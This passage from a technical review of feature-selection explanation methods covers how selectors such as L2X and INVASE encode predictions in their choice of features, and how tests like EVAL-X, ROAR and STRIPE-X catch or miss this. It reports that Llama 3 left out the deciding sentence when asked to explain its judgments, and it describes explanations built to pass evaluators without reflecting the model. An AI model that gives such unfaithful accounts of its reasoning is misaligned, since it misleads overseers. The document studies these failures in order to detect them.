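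They also describe a selector that would exploit the gap. It is supposed to select the observations that distinguish bacterial pneumonia from a common cold. Instead, it selects the patient's height when the full record makes pneumonia likely, and hair colour otherwise. Neither has anything to do with pneumonia, but a predictor that checks which of the two fields is filled in can be as accurate as one that reads the whole record.

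### One pixel per digit

Jethani and colleagues found that L2X can learn such a code in practice. They trained it on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. They tried limits of between 1 and 200 selected pixels per image and kept the smallest limit at which the predictor's accuracy stayed within 5% of the 97.8% achieved by a network using the whole image. That limit was one pixel, from which L2X's predictor identified the digit in 96.0% of the images.

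They then gave the same pixels to an evaluator, a separate model trained on images with randomly hidden pixels. The choice of hidden pixels did not depend on the digit, so the evaluator could learn only from the values of the visible pixels. Its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as always answering "1", the most common digit in the test images.

The evaluator was trained on images with about half their pixels visible, so it may have classified single-pixel images less accurately than a perfect evaluator would. But a pixel chosen without regard to the digit could not separate ten digits with 96% accuracy, so the selector must have classified the image itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

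### One position for each class

Jethani and colleagues prove that such a code is the best possible solution to the training problem when the input fully determines the class, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalizes every selected feature. They state in their first lemma that, under these conditions, the best selector picks at most one feature per input.

The proof constructs the code by assigning a different pixel position to each of the ten digits, which is possible if the image has at least ten pixels. The selector is a neural network that processes the whole image, so it can identify the digit and select the assigned pixel. Once the predictor learns which position stands for which digit, it is always right, and selecting more pixels would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. A selection that marked the strokes distinguishing a 3 from an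 8 would do worse on the training objective, because it would use more pixels to reach the same accuracy.

An empty selection is also a signal, and it incurs a smaller penalty than one that includes features. Jethani and colleagues built their own jointly trained selector as a control, and for some 1s and 7s it selected only a few pixels or none. L2X doesn't penalize each selected feature, but the same reasoning applies if the user chooses the smallest k that keeps the predictor accurate, as Jethani and colleagues did with the digits.

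The code works only if the predictor can distinguish a masked feature from a real value. The lemma assumes a mask symbol that no feature ever takes as its value. Ellinson and colleagues note that any fixed number, including zero, works for a continuous feature, because such a feature practically never has exactly that value.

If the input doesn't fully determine the class, the selection can signal a probability instead. The number of ways to select at most two of d features is

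$$1+d+\frac{d(d-1)}{2},$$

which is 307,721 for the pixels of a digit image. Each of these selections can stand for a different set of class probabilities. Even a table with 11 columns has 67 of them, enough to pass on a patient's risk in steps of about 1.5 percentage points. A predictor whose probabilities are as well calibrated as those of a model using every feature is therefore no proof that the selected values matter.

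The lemma describes the best solution, which training may not reach. In the digit experiment, INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation with so many features. The lemma shows that better training would not solve the encoding problem, because it would bring the selector closer to encoding the prediction in its selection.

### Private codes in text

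Researchers working on text had found this problem earlier. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls it degeneration and gives a simple example in which the selector picks the first word of a negative text and the last word of a positive one. The "handshake" that Camburu and colleagues filtered out of their beer-review test is another example.

The 2019 paper looks for such codes in reviews of beers' appearance. One positive review mentions a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", but the selector picked only the words describing the beer's dark-brown colour. Most of these reviews begin with the colour, so the paper suggests that the selector may have divided the colour words into two groups, one for each class. Accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier using the full text, which indicates that the code did not work well on new reviews. The example is not conclusive,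 because some colours may really go with better ratings.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. In it, the selector also received the class predicted from the full text and could select only about eight words per review. A new classifier was then trained on the words the selector had left out.

| Selection | Accuracy from selected words | Accuracy from the remaining words |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
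| Selector that also receives the predicted class | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same selector, trained to leave little behind | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The second selector's words were almost as good as the full text, which gave 87.1%, but removing them did less damage than removing words at random. If the selector had picked the words that expressed the reviewer's opinion, the remaining text should have been harder to classify, as it was when training penalised the selector for leaving useful words behind. The choice of words probably signalled the class that the selector had received.

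Other work on text reaches the same conclusion about the training objective. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) describes a code in which selecting a single comma signals one class and selecting a single full stop signals the other. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (2023) notes that maximising mutual information, as L2X does, does not prevent a shared code if both networks are powerful enough to develop one. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls selections "Trojan explanations" if they carry information in ways the user would not expect, such as highlighting the beginning of a text for one class and the end for another. It argues that training gives a model no incentive to avoid them unless it explicitly discourages them.

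### Features that decide which others matter

A selector can also leave an important feature out of its selection while choosing others that are relevant. Jethani and colleagues illustrate this with patients who have chest pain. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, images of the heart help predict whether the patient will die. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can pick the heart images for the first group and the X-ray for the second. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which image it receives, so selecting troponin as well would add nothing. A doctor reading the explanation would not learn that the prediction depended on troponin.

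Troponin is a control-flow feature here, and their second lemma covers such features in general. Suppose a decision tree generates the output, and each of its leaves uses a different subset of features, though the subsets may overlap. One selector picks every feature on the path to the leaf, including those that decide the branches. Another picks only the features used at the leaf. Because each subset belongs to only one leaf, the predictor can identify the correct rule from either selection and predicts equally well with both. The second selector uses fewer features, so any penalty per feature favours it.

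Jethani and colleagues checked this on the three generated data sets where the sign of feature 11 determines which formula applies. The table shows how often each selector picked that feature.

| Data set | L2X | INVASE |
|---|---|---|
| Product or squares | 24.3% | 41.1% |
| Product or additive | 31.2% | 47.2% |
| Squares or additive | 61.5% | 37.6% |

REAL-X, a selector whose predictor trains separately, picked the feature every time. The lemma implies that the best jointly trained selector would never pick it. Jethani and colleagues explain INVASE's departure from the lemma by incomplete training, and L2X's by values of k large enough that leaving the feature out has no benefit.

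Ellinson and colleagues identify another way to hide such a feature, which works even if every rule uses the same other features. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea at higher temperatures. The selector can include the temperature only on cold days, and the predictor can learn that a missing temperature means "warm". This reduces the penalty for selecting features, and the predictions are as good as before.

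They prove that a code of this kind can hide the feature at least as often as the feature's value falls in its most common range. In the generated data, feature 11 is negative half the time and positive half the time, so the code can hide it for half of the inputs. Over 20 runs on each data set, INVASE picked feature 11 for about 51% of inputs and L2X for about 58%. These rates are close to one half, but that is only weak evidence that the methods used this particular code. In single runs on versions of the data with correlated features, INVASE's rate ranged from 6% to 84%.

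Feature 11 nevertheless accounts for nearly all of INVASE's omissions. In Ellinson and colleagues' runs, INVASE found 90%, 83% and 90% of the true features on the three data sets. Adding feature 11 wherever it was missing would raise all three figures to at least 99.8%. A selector can therefore come first in a known-answer test, as INVASE did on these data sets, while often leaving out the one feature that matters for every input.

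A selector that leaves out a control-flow feature is not necessarily using a code. LIME has no predictor to receive a code, yet in one run by Ellinson and colleagues it ranked feature 11 among its top five for only 18% of inputs, compared with 81% for SHAP. The evidence that INVASE uses a code is stronger because its predictor remained accurate. On the first data set in the table, Jethani and colleagues measured 71.3% accuracy for INVASE's predictor, slightly above the 70.1% for the predictor that was trained separately and always received feature 11.

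### A definition of encoding

Puli and colleagues give one definition that covers all these cases. They treat an explanation as a pair, made up of the selection v and the values a of the selected features. Let E<sub>v</sub> be 1 if the explanation method selects exactly the features in v for a given input, and 0 otherwise. The explanation is encoding if, for some set of explanations that occurs with more than zero probability, the output y still depends on E<sub>v</sub> once the values are known:

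$$q(y\mid x_v=a,\;E_v=1)\;\neq\;q(y\mid x_v=a).$$

The right-hand side is the prediction based only on the values of the selected features. The left-hand side also uses the fact that the method selected those features. The two can differ only if the visible values do not fully determine which features the method selects, and if knowing the selection gives more information about y. A method therefore cannot encode if it selects the same features for every input or chooses between features according to irrelevant noise. Explanations based on noise may still be useless, so passing this test does not make an explanation good.

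Puli and colleagues describe three types of encoding:

- **By position.** The location of the selected feature signals the output, as in the digit images and the choice between height and hair colour.
- **By prediction.** The method first works out the output from the whole input, then selects a feature whose value suggests that output. Suppose a review reads "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." The method uses "not great" to conclude that the review is negative, but selects "terrible", because that word on its own is a stronger sign of a negative review. It describes the day rather than the film.
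- **By omitted control flow.** The method uses a feature to decide which others to show, then leaves that feature out, as with troponin.

A small example is enough to check the definition by hand. An input has three independent bits, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. With probability 0.9, y equals a if c is 1 and b if c is 0. The explanation shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, so it always shows the bit that y is likely to equal and never shows c.

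Suppose the explanation shows that a = 1. Someone who knows only this value must average over both values of c. If c is 1, the probability that y = 1 is 0.9. If c is 0, y depends on b, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the probability is 0.5. The average is 0.7. But the method selects a only when c is 1, so someone who also knows this rule can conclude that the probability is 0.9.

| What is known | Probability that y = 1 |
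|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.7 |
| a = 1, and the method selected a | 0.9 |
| a = 1, and the method selected b | 0.5 |

This explanation names the bit that y followed, but it doesn't show why that bit mattered. If a is 0 and b is 1, changing c from 0 to 1 changes the explanation from "b = 1" to "a = 0" and the most likely output from 1 to 0. A user who sees only the explanations would find that the explanation and the output had both changed while a and b stayed the same. Showing c with the selected bit solves the problem, because the user can then get a probability of 0.9 from a = 1 and c = 1 without knowing how the method selects. Some evaluators still score the encoding explanation higher than one that always shows c.

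In *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval*, Lyu (2025) makes a related distinction between information about the label and information about unselected features, either of which can leak to the predictor. The one-pixel code leaks the label. In the three-bit example, the selection leaks the value of c, which helps predict y only when combined with a or b.

Encoding can occur even when a selector and a predictor are not trained together. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a large language model that had not been trained to signal anything to a predictor, to judge short film reviews and select all the words on which it had based its answer. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and ended either with "that is it" or with an instruction to swap the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that applied to the film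 but left out the closing sentence, even though that sentence determined which adjective applied.

### What the unchanged target model can read

In the one-pixel result, the selector and predictor were trained together on the true labels, with no separate target model. They could learn the same code from a target model's labels, because a model's predicted class is a function of the input. In either case, the accuracy of the jointly trained predictor is not evidence that the selected values are sufficient.

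An arbitrary code of positions cannot explain L2X's post-hoc accuracy of 95.8% on the 3s and 8s, because post-hoc accuracy is measured with the unchanged target model instead of the predictor. The target model never trained with the selector, so it has not learned to associate the positions of selected pixels with particular digits. L2X also cannot learn to exploit accidental responses of the target model to particular gaps in the image, because its training runs that model only on complete inputs. Jethani and colleagues raise a separate objection to post-hoc accuracy, that the masked inputs are out of distribution.

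Post-hoc accuracy gives much less protection against encoding by prediction. In the review of the terrible day, a target model that receives only "terrible" will probably answer "negative", as it did for the full text, even if it originally relied on "not great". The test counts this as a success. A selector that can predict the target model's answer needs only to find words that fit that answer, and a long film review usually contains some. The 90.8% that L2X achieved with ten words per review could therefore come from a selector that finds the words the target model relied on or from one that finds words typical of the predicted class. LIME and SHAP can raise a similar concern, known as label leakage, because they too explain a class that has already been chosen.

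## Evaluators trained to predict from incomplete inputs

Measuring post-hoc accuracy involves running the target model on inputs unlike its training data, while a predictor trained alongside a selector can learn to infer the label from which features were selected rather than from their values. Training a separate model on incomplete inputs, and using it only for scoring, might avoid both problems, depending on how the tester chooses the features to hide during that training.

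### Removing features and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed an image test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The tester replaces a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Low accuracy counts in the explanation's favour because it means the removed pixels held information the remaining ones could not supply.

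Hooker and colleagues used ResNet-50, which classifies 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. After they removed 90% of the pixels at random, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, not from lost information.

They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carry information about the class. The worst possible ranking puts the other 12 first. When they removed features in that order without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 had been removed.

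Hooker and colleagues take this as proof that retraining is needed, but the example can also be used to argue against ROAR. Their formula adds the same random noise, in different proportions, to all 16 features. The best linear model gives weight to the 12 "uninformative" features because it can use them to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model relied on those 12 features, so its accuracy fell when they were removed. The retrained model could cancel the noise with the four features it had left. ROAR's result was therefore correct about the data but wrong about the target model. Hsia and colleagues object to retraining in general because it changes the model under test. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model too.

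ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ranking methods on three image collections, which required 540 altered data sets and 2,700 trained networks, five for each data set. All 18 methods build on a network's gradients, so the results don't cover LIME, SHAP or trained selectors. The table gives some of the accuracies on ImageNet. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients from 15 noisy copies of an image, while VarGrad takes the variance of those copies' gradients. The last column comes from a variant called "keep and retrain", in which higher accuracy is better.

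| Pixels ranked by | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge filter that ignores the model | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradients | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 |

When the test removes the pixels each method ranks highest, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients do worse than chance, while VarGrad does far better. When the test keeps only those pixels, the order reverses and VarGrad comes last, ten points below chance. Hooker and colleagues consider keeping pixels the weaker test because most of its scores are close together. Still, the reversal means retraining does not remove the conflict between sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

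### Reading the holes

A retrained network can also learn from the pattern of missing pixels. The explanation method chooses the gaps in every training and test image after processing the whole image. Jethani and colleagues point out that a network trained on such images can learn any information encoded in the gaps. With L2X's one-pixel selections, keep and retrain would train a new network under the same conditions as L2X's own predictor, so the new network could learn the same code.

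When the tester removes the selected pixels, a leak has the opposite effect. Suppose an explanation marks exactly the strokes of a handwritten 3. Replacing them with grey leaves a hole in the shape of a 3. The retrained network learns to recognise the hole, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR would give a bad score to a good explanation.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another way the shape of the mask affects the score. They transformed finished attribution maps without using the model or the data. This could not add information about the model, yet the ROAR scores often improved. They attribute this to ROAR's tendency to give blurry masks better scores, which they found on three image collections. This tendency may help explain the table above, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tend to remove whole objects, while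 the other methods remove pixels scattered over the image. A network can often predict an isolated missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a missing object.

A later variant, ROAD, is meant to hide the shape of the gaps by filling them with noisy estimates of the missing pixels. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still reports ROAD scores to limit leakage through the shape of the removed region. But Song and colleagues found the same association with blurriness in ROAD, so a better ROAD score is not enough to show that an attribution contains more information about the model.

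### FRESH and two accounts of it

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) presents FRESH, a method that trains a new model on the selected features for a different purpose, to build a text classifier whose explanations are meant to be faithful from the start. A support model trained on complete texts scores each word's importance, and the scores may come from gradients, attention or LIME. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken passage. A new classifier then trains and predicts on these extracts alone.

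The new classifier loses little accuracy on some tasks. Given 30% of each film review, it reached an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a classifier given the full text. Given 10% of each medical trial abstract, it reached 0.68, compared with 0.73. Jain and colleagues call the extracts faithful explanations of the new classifier, which receives no other input. They do not claim that the extracts explain the support model, and they say its importance scores need not be faithful. FRESH therefore cannot be used to show that an explanation of an existing model is faithful.

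Puli and colleagues describe FRESH as an evaluation that deletes the selected words and predicts the label from the remaining text. This differs from the procedure that Jain and colleagues published. Puli and colleagues prove that the version they describe can give its best score to an encoding explanation.

The published procedure has the same weakness, for a different reason. In the three-bit example, c decides whether y follows a or b, and the encoding explanation shows only the bit that applies. A classifier trained on these single bits would be right 90% of the time, matching the best classifier that uses all three, even though it never receives c. The explanation therefore omits the reason each bit was selected. Jain and colleagues concede that their approach cannot readily explain why the extractor chose a particular passage.

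### One evaluator for every selection

EVAL-X, the evaluator with which Jethani and colleagues exposed L2X's one-pixel code, avoids training on the explanation method's own gaps. For each training example, a coin toss decides whether to hide each feature, so about half of them disappear. The evaluator learns to predict the label y from what is left:

$$\max_{\eta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(0.5)}\bigl[\log q_\eta\bigl(y\mid m(x,r)\bigr)\bigr].$$

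Here r is the row of coin tosses, m(x, r) is the input with the chosen features hidden, and η is the evaluator's parameters. Because the tosses don't depend on the input, which features are hidden carries no information about y. Jethani and colleagues prove that for every subset of features, a perfectly trained evaluator outputs the true probability of each class given those features' values.

To score a selector, the tester hides the features it left out, runs the evaluator on the rest, and compares the evaluator's accuracy with that of the selector's own predictor. A large gap suggests that the selector encodes its prediction in its choice of features. On the digits, accuracy fell to 11.4% for L2X and from 93.1% to 50.3% for INVASE. On chest X-rays showing either an enlarged or a normal heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, barely better than guessing, since the two classes are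 about equally common.

The gap isn't always proof of a code. INVASE's selections hardly varied from digit to digit, so its loss of 43 points must come from small variations between them, from the evaluator's own errors, or from both. Such errors are likely when a selection is small, because the evaluator's training images have 392 visible pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 14, and practically never have only a few. EVAL-X is supposed to avoid out-of-distribution inputs, but very small selections are still out of distribution.

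Jethani and colleagues checked the evaluator on the generated data with 11 features, where they could train a separate model for each of the 2,048 subsets of features. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Data set | L2X, EVAL-X | L2X, separate models | INVASE, EVAL-X | INVASE, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product or squares | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
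| Product or additive | 0.771 | 0.776 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| Squares or additive | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.868 | 0.870 |

EVAL-X underestimates every score, usually by a small amount. Jethani and colleagues say the trend among the methods stays the same, but on the first data set L2X narrowly beats INVASE under EVAL-X and loses to it under the separate models. This close comparison reverses with only 11 features, so small differences on images or long texts are weak evidence that one method is better.

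If the labels are a target model's outputs, a perfect evaluator's output for a feature subset S equals v(S) in SHAP with exact conditional expectations. Using such an evaluator therefore means choosing "true to the data" in the dispute over whether attributions should be true to the model or true to the data.

### Ten words chosen to fit the answer

Hsia and colleagues tried to get a good EVAL-X score with explanations that do not explain the classifier's predictions. They took a film-review classifier with 92.5% accuracy and counted how often each word appeared in positive and in negative training reviews. For a new review, they took the classifier's predicted label and selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label, measured by the ratio of the two frequencies. They used nothing else from the classifier, so the selection would have been the same if the classifier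 had relied on entirely different words to reach that label.

| Words selected | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X accuracy (%) | 61.5 | 77.6 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 91.7 | 92.4 |

Jethani and colleagues said that encoding should appear as a sharp decline in accuracy. Hsia and colleagues defined "sharp" as a drop of 10 points, and ten words were enough to meet this threshold. The average drop at ten words met it only narrowly, and with a standard deviation of 5.4 points across the five evaluators, some of them probably fell below it. The result at twenty words is much less doubtful.

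They also used the evaluator itself to select words. Anyone who has the evaluator can search a review for a single word that makes it output the predicted label. The evaluator's accuracy on that word then equals the classifier's accuracy on the full review. To select words without access to the evaluator, they trained four imitations of it on the same data and combined their votes. With 50 words or more, the selections again passed.

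EVAL-X only measures whether the visible values predict the label, and the ten words do, since "terrible" is evidence of a bad review however it was selected. Passing EVAL-X therefore doesn't show what a target model relied on. The experiment shows that a method with no knowledge of the classifier's workings can pass, but not how it would rank against methods that query the classifier, because Hsia and colleagues did not score LIME, SHAP or a trained selector.

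### Weak and strong detection

Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for a test. A test weakly detects encoding if no encoding explanation can get the best possible score. It strongly detects encoding if every non-encoding explanation scores higher than every encoding one. They prove that EVAL-X meets the weak standard but not the strong one when the score is the average log probability the evaluator assigns to the correct label.

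Weak detection holds because the best prediction from part of the input cannot, on average, beat the best prediction from the complete input. A selection can therefore reach the best score only if its values predict y as well as the complete input does. In that case, knowing which features the method selected does not improve the prediction, so the explanation does not encode.

In practice, users ask for short explanations, and a short explanation may be unable to reach the best score. Below the maximum, weak detection guarantees nothing. The three-bit example shows what can happen. The encoding explanation shows the bit that y equals 90% of the time, but the evaluator gives that value a probability of only 0.7. In natural logarithms, the score is

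$$0.9\ln 0.7+0.1\ln 0.3\approx-0.44 .$$

An explanation that always shows a does not encode, and it scores 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3, or about −0.61. One that always shows c scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69, because c alone does not predict y. Among explanations limited to one bit, EVAL-X therefore gives the highest score to the one that encodes. If the limit is two bits, showing c and the bit that applies scores −0.33, which is the maximum.

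This result depends on scoring with logarithms. If the tester measures accuracy instead, the evaluator guesses that y equals the visible bit and is right 90% of the time, the same as with the full input, so the encoding explanation ties for the best score. Puli and colleagues found that both accuracy and AUROC can fail even weak detection in this way. Jethani and colleagues and Hsia and colleagues reported those two measures, so the results with ten and twenty words do not contradict the proof.

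ROAR also fails the weak standard. When c is 1, the encoding explanation selects a, and removing it leaves b and c, which do not predict y in that case, either alone or together. When c is 0, removing the selected input leaves a and c, which do not predict y either. The retrained model can do no better than chance, so the encoding explanation gets the best possible ROAR score.

### A penalty for encoding

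To get strong detection, Puli and colleagues add a penalty to EVAL-X. They call the result STRIPE-X:

$$\mathrm{STRIPE\text{-}X}_\alpha(e)=\mathrm{EVAL\text{-}X}(e)-\alpha\,\phi(e),\qquad \phi(e)=\mathbb{E}_{(v,a)}\bigl[I(E_v;\,y\mid x_v=a)\bigr].$$

As in the definition of encoding, E<sub>v</sub> indicates whether the method selects exactly the features v, and a denotes their values. The penalty φ is the mutual information between E<sub>v</sub> and the output given a, averaged over the explanations the method produces. It is zero exactly when the explanation does not encode. The user chooses the weight α.

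To estimate φ, the tester runs the explanation method on the data, records its selections, and trains a separate classifier to predict from the visible values whether the method would have made this selection. The classifier predicts both with and without the label y. If the label improves the prediction, the selection and the label are connected in a way that the visible values do not account for. In the three-bit example, suppose a is visible and equals 1. The method selects a whenever c is 1, which is half the time. If y is also 1, the probability that the method selected a rises to 0.64, and if y is 0, it falls to 0.17. Averaging the divergence between these predictions and one half gives φ ≈ 0.102.

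| Explanation | EVAL-X | Penalty term φ | STRIPE-X, weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and the bit that applies | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Only the bit that applies (encoding) | −0.44 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

The last score, −0.69, is also a threshold. If an explanation does not encode, its values at worst provide no information about y, and the evaluator must predict from the overall class frequencies. For two equally common classes, this gives a score of ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the estimates are accurate, any score below the threshold therefore shows that the explanation encodes, so a tester can check a single explanation method without comparing it to another.

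Under strong detection, an empty selection scores −0.69 and beats an encoding explanation that shows the bit y followed, because the empty selection doesn't encode. STRIPE-X ranks the absence of encoding above everything else, but a user choosing between only those two explanations may well prefer the encoding one.

### Cats, dogs and film reviews

Puli and colleagues tested the three scores on images made of four patches. The two right patches each show a cat or a dog, and the colour of the upper-left patch, blue or red, determines which of the two animals provides the label. They wrote five explanation rules by hand. The "fixed" rule always shows the lower animal. The position code shows one of the two coloured patches on the left, depending on the label. The rule that encodes by prediction shows whichever patch best matches the label predicted from the whole image. Higher is better for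 all three scores, and the ROAR score here appears to be the retrained model's loss.

| Explanation | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal that applies | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Fixed | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Position code | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| Encoding by prediction | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The animal that applies, without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

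ROAR cannot distinguish the best explanation from two of the three encoding explanations. EVAL-X ranks the best explanation first but ranks those two above the fixed rule. STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below −0.69, and the best explanation and the fixed rule above it. REAL-X's selections also scored below −0.69.

The scores also show how inaccurate the trained models were. Colour and the right animal determine the label completely, so a perfect evaluator would have scored the best explanation at 0 instead of −0.34. The penalty was further off for the rule that shows the right animal without the colour. If the visible animal is a dog, the label is certainly "dog" when the colour points to that patch, and "dog" half the time when it does not. Perfect models would therefore have given a penalty term of about 0.22, but the published scores imply 0.023, roughly a tenth of that.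 The rule still fell below the threshold because the penalty's weight was 20. With a weight of 10, it would have scored about −0.64 and passed.

The evidence on Llama 3's explanations of film reviews is less sensitive to the penalty's weight. Puli and colleagues generated 10,000 reviews and kept the 8,136 for which Llama 3 made one of its five most common selections. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to serve as the evaluator and to estimate the penalty. The selections scored −0.497 under EVAL-X, above the threshold of −0.69. The penalty term was 0.114, which lowered the STRIPE-X score to −2.78. Any weight above about 1.7 would have put the score below the threshold. This fits the direct observation that Llama 3 usually left out the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied.

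The prompt may have contributed to the omission, since the model was instructed to include all the words it had looked at but also as few words as possible. The explanations encode either way, but the experiment does not show how often Llama 3 would leave out such a sentence under a clearer instruction.

### Errors, weights and duplicate features

A bad evaluator can give a worthless explanation a high score. Puli and colleagues give an example with four features, in which y is 1 if exactly one of the two middle features is 1, and the outer two are noise. Suppose the evaluator has wrongly learned to predict 1 with certainty whenever only the first feature is visible, and 0 with certainty whenever only the last one is. An explanation that shows the first feature when y is 1 and the last when y is 0 then gets a perfect score. Hsia and colleagues exploited the same kind of weakness when they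 found single words by searching the evaluator, since a word only has to produce the right output from that particular model.

The penalty does not remove this problem, because it also depends on trained models. A large weight magnifies any error in φ, so a non-encoding explanation can score badly, while a small weight lets some encoding go undetected. Puli and colleagues chose 20 because it separated known encoding explanations from known non-encoding ones. Their theorem guarantees only that a large enough weight exists for any given pair of explanations. Weaker encoding may require a larger weight, so no single value is certain to work for every method.

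More data and better training would reduce these errors, but they would not help with duplicate features. In the earlier example, x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the target model uses only x₁. Suppose the evaluator is trained on the target model's own outputs and the explanation always shows x₂. The value of x₂ determines the output exactly, so EVAL-X gives the explanation the best possible score, 0. The selection never varies, so STRIPE-X's penalty is also 0, and it too gives a perfect score to a feature the model ignores.

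These evaluators cannot distinguish a model that uses x₁ from one that uses x₂, because they train on pairs of real inputs and outputs, with some of the input hidden, and both models produce exactly the same pairs. ROAR cannot distinguish them either. Removing one feature leaves the other to replace it, so both features get an equally poor score. Only a test that runs the target model on altered inputs can separate the two cases, and that brings back the unfamiliar inputs these evaluators were designed to avoid.

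### Which test catches which failure

The table assumes well-trained models and, for STRIPE-X, a large enough weight. "Partly" means the faulty explanation cannot get the best score but can still beat one without the fault, or that the test catches the fault only on some inputs. "Depends" means the answer changes with the replacement value. EVAL-X refers to the version that uses logarithms.

| Test | Code of positions | Features chosen to fit the answer | Missing control-flow feature | Unused duplicate of a used feature |
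|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the selector's own predictor | No | No | No | No |
| Post-hoc accuracy | Yes | No | Depends | Depends |
| Comprehensiveness | Yes | Partly | No | Depends |
| ROAR | Yes | No | No | No |
| Keep and retrain | No | No | No | No |
| EVAL-X | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| STRIPE-X | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

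## Trained explainers designed not to signal the prediction

L2X and INVASE can signal the prediction because their predictors learn from the selector's own choices. Later selectors are designed to prevent this. REAL-X trains the predictor on random selections, while LEX and Hide&Seek change what replaces a hidden feature.

### A predictor trained on random masks

Jethani and colleagues published REAL-X together with EVAL-X. REAL-X's predictor trains as the evaluator does, on inputs with randomly hidden features. The selector then trains to maximise

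$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[\log q_{\theta}\bigl(y\mid m(x,s)\bigr)-\lambda|s|\bigr],$$

where s is the selection, m(x, s) is the input with the other features hidden, q<sub>θ</sub> is the predictor and λ is the cost of each selected feature. INVASE's selector pursues much the same objective, but INVASE also adjusts the predictor to the selections. Suppose the selector starts to mark every 3 with the same background pixel. INVASE's predictor would learn what the mark means. REAL-X's predictor has received that pixel alongside every digit, so the mark tells it almost nothing.

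To separate the effect of this change from that of the training algorithm, Jethani and colleagues also built BASE-X, the jointly trained control mentioned earlier, which uses the same optimisation method and penalty as REAL-X. They compared the selectors on the three generated data sets where feature 11 is the control-flow feature. The table gives the range over the three sets, in per cent.

| Method | Feature 11 selected | True features found | Selected features that are irrelevant |
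|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100 | 93.5–98.4 | 2.6–10.7 |
| BASE-X | 24.5–35.0 | 75.6–84.7 | 1.1–1.6 |
| INVASE | 37.6–47.2 | 80.4–86.3 | 1.1–3.1 |
| L2X | 24.3–61.5 | 78.5–81.1 | 19.0–22.0 |

BASE-X missed feature 11 about as often as the older methods, so the gain comes from the separate predictor rather than from better optimisation. The method with the separate predictor does select a larger share of irrelevant features than INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to the predictor's harder task, since it has to handle any random subset of features.

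On the handwritten digits, REAL-X kept most of its accuracy when EVAL-X replaced its own predictor. The last column of the next table comes from a different experiment, in which two radiologists ranked the methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays, with ties allowed.

| Method | Digits, own predictor | Digits, EVAL-X | Average rank by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 1.08 |
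| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 2.29 |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 2.85 |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 3.57 |

The EVAL-X column favours REAL-X by design, because REAL-X's predictor is trained exactly as the evaluator is, so its selector in effect trains for the test. Even so, REAL-X scores seven points lower in that column than in the other. Perfectly trained versions of the two networks would agree, so the drop has to come from their errors. Most likely, the selector learned which selections happen to get the right answer from its own predictor, since separate training only stops the predictor from adapting to the selector.

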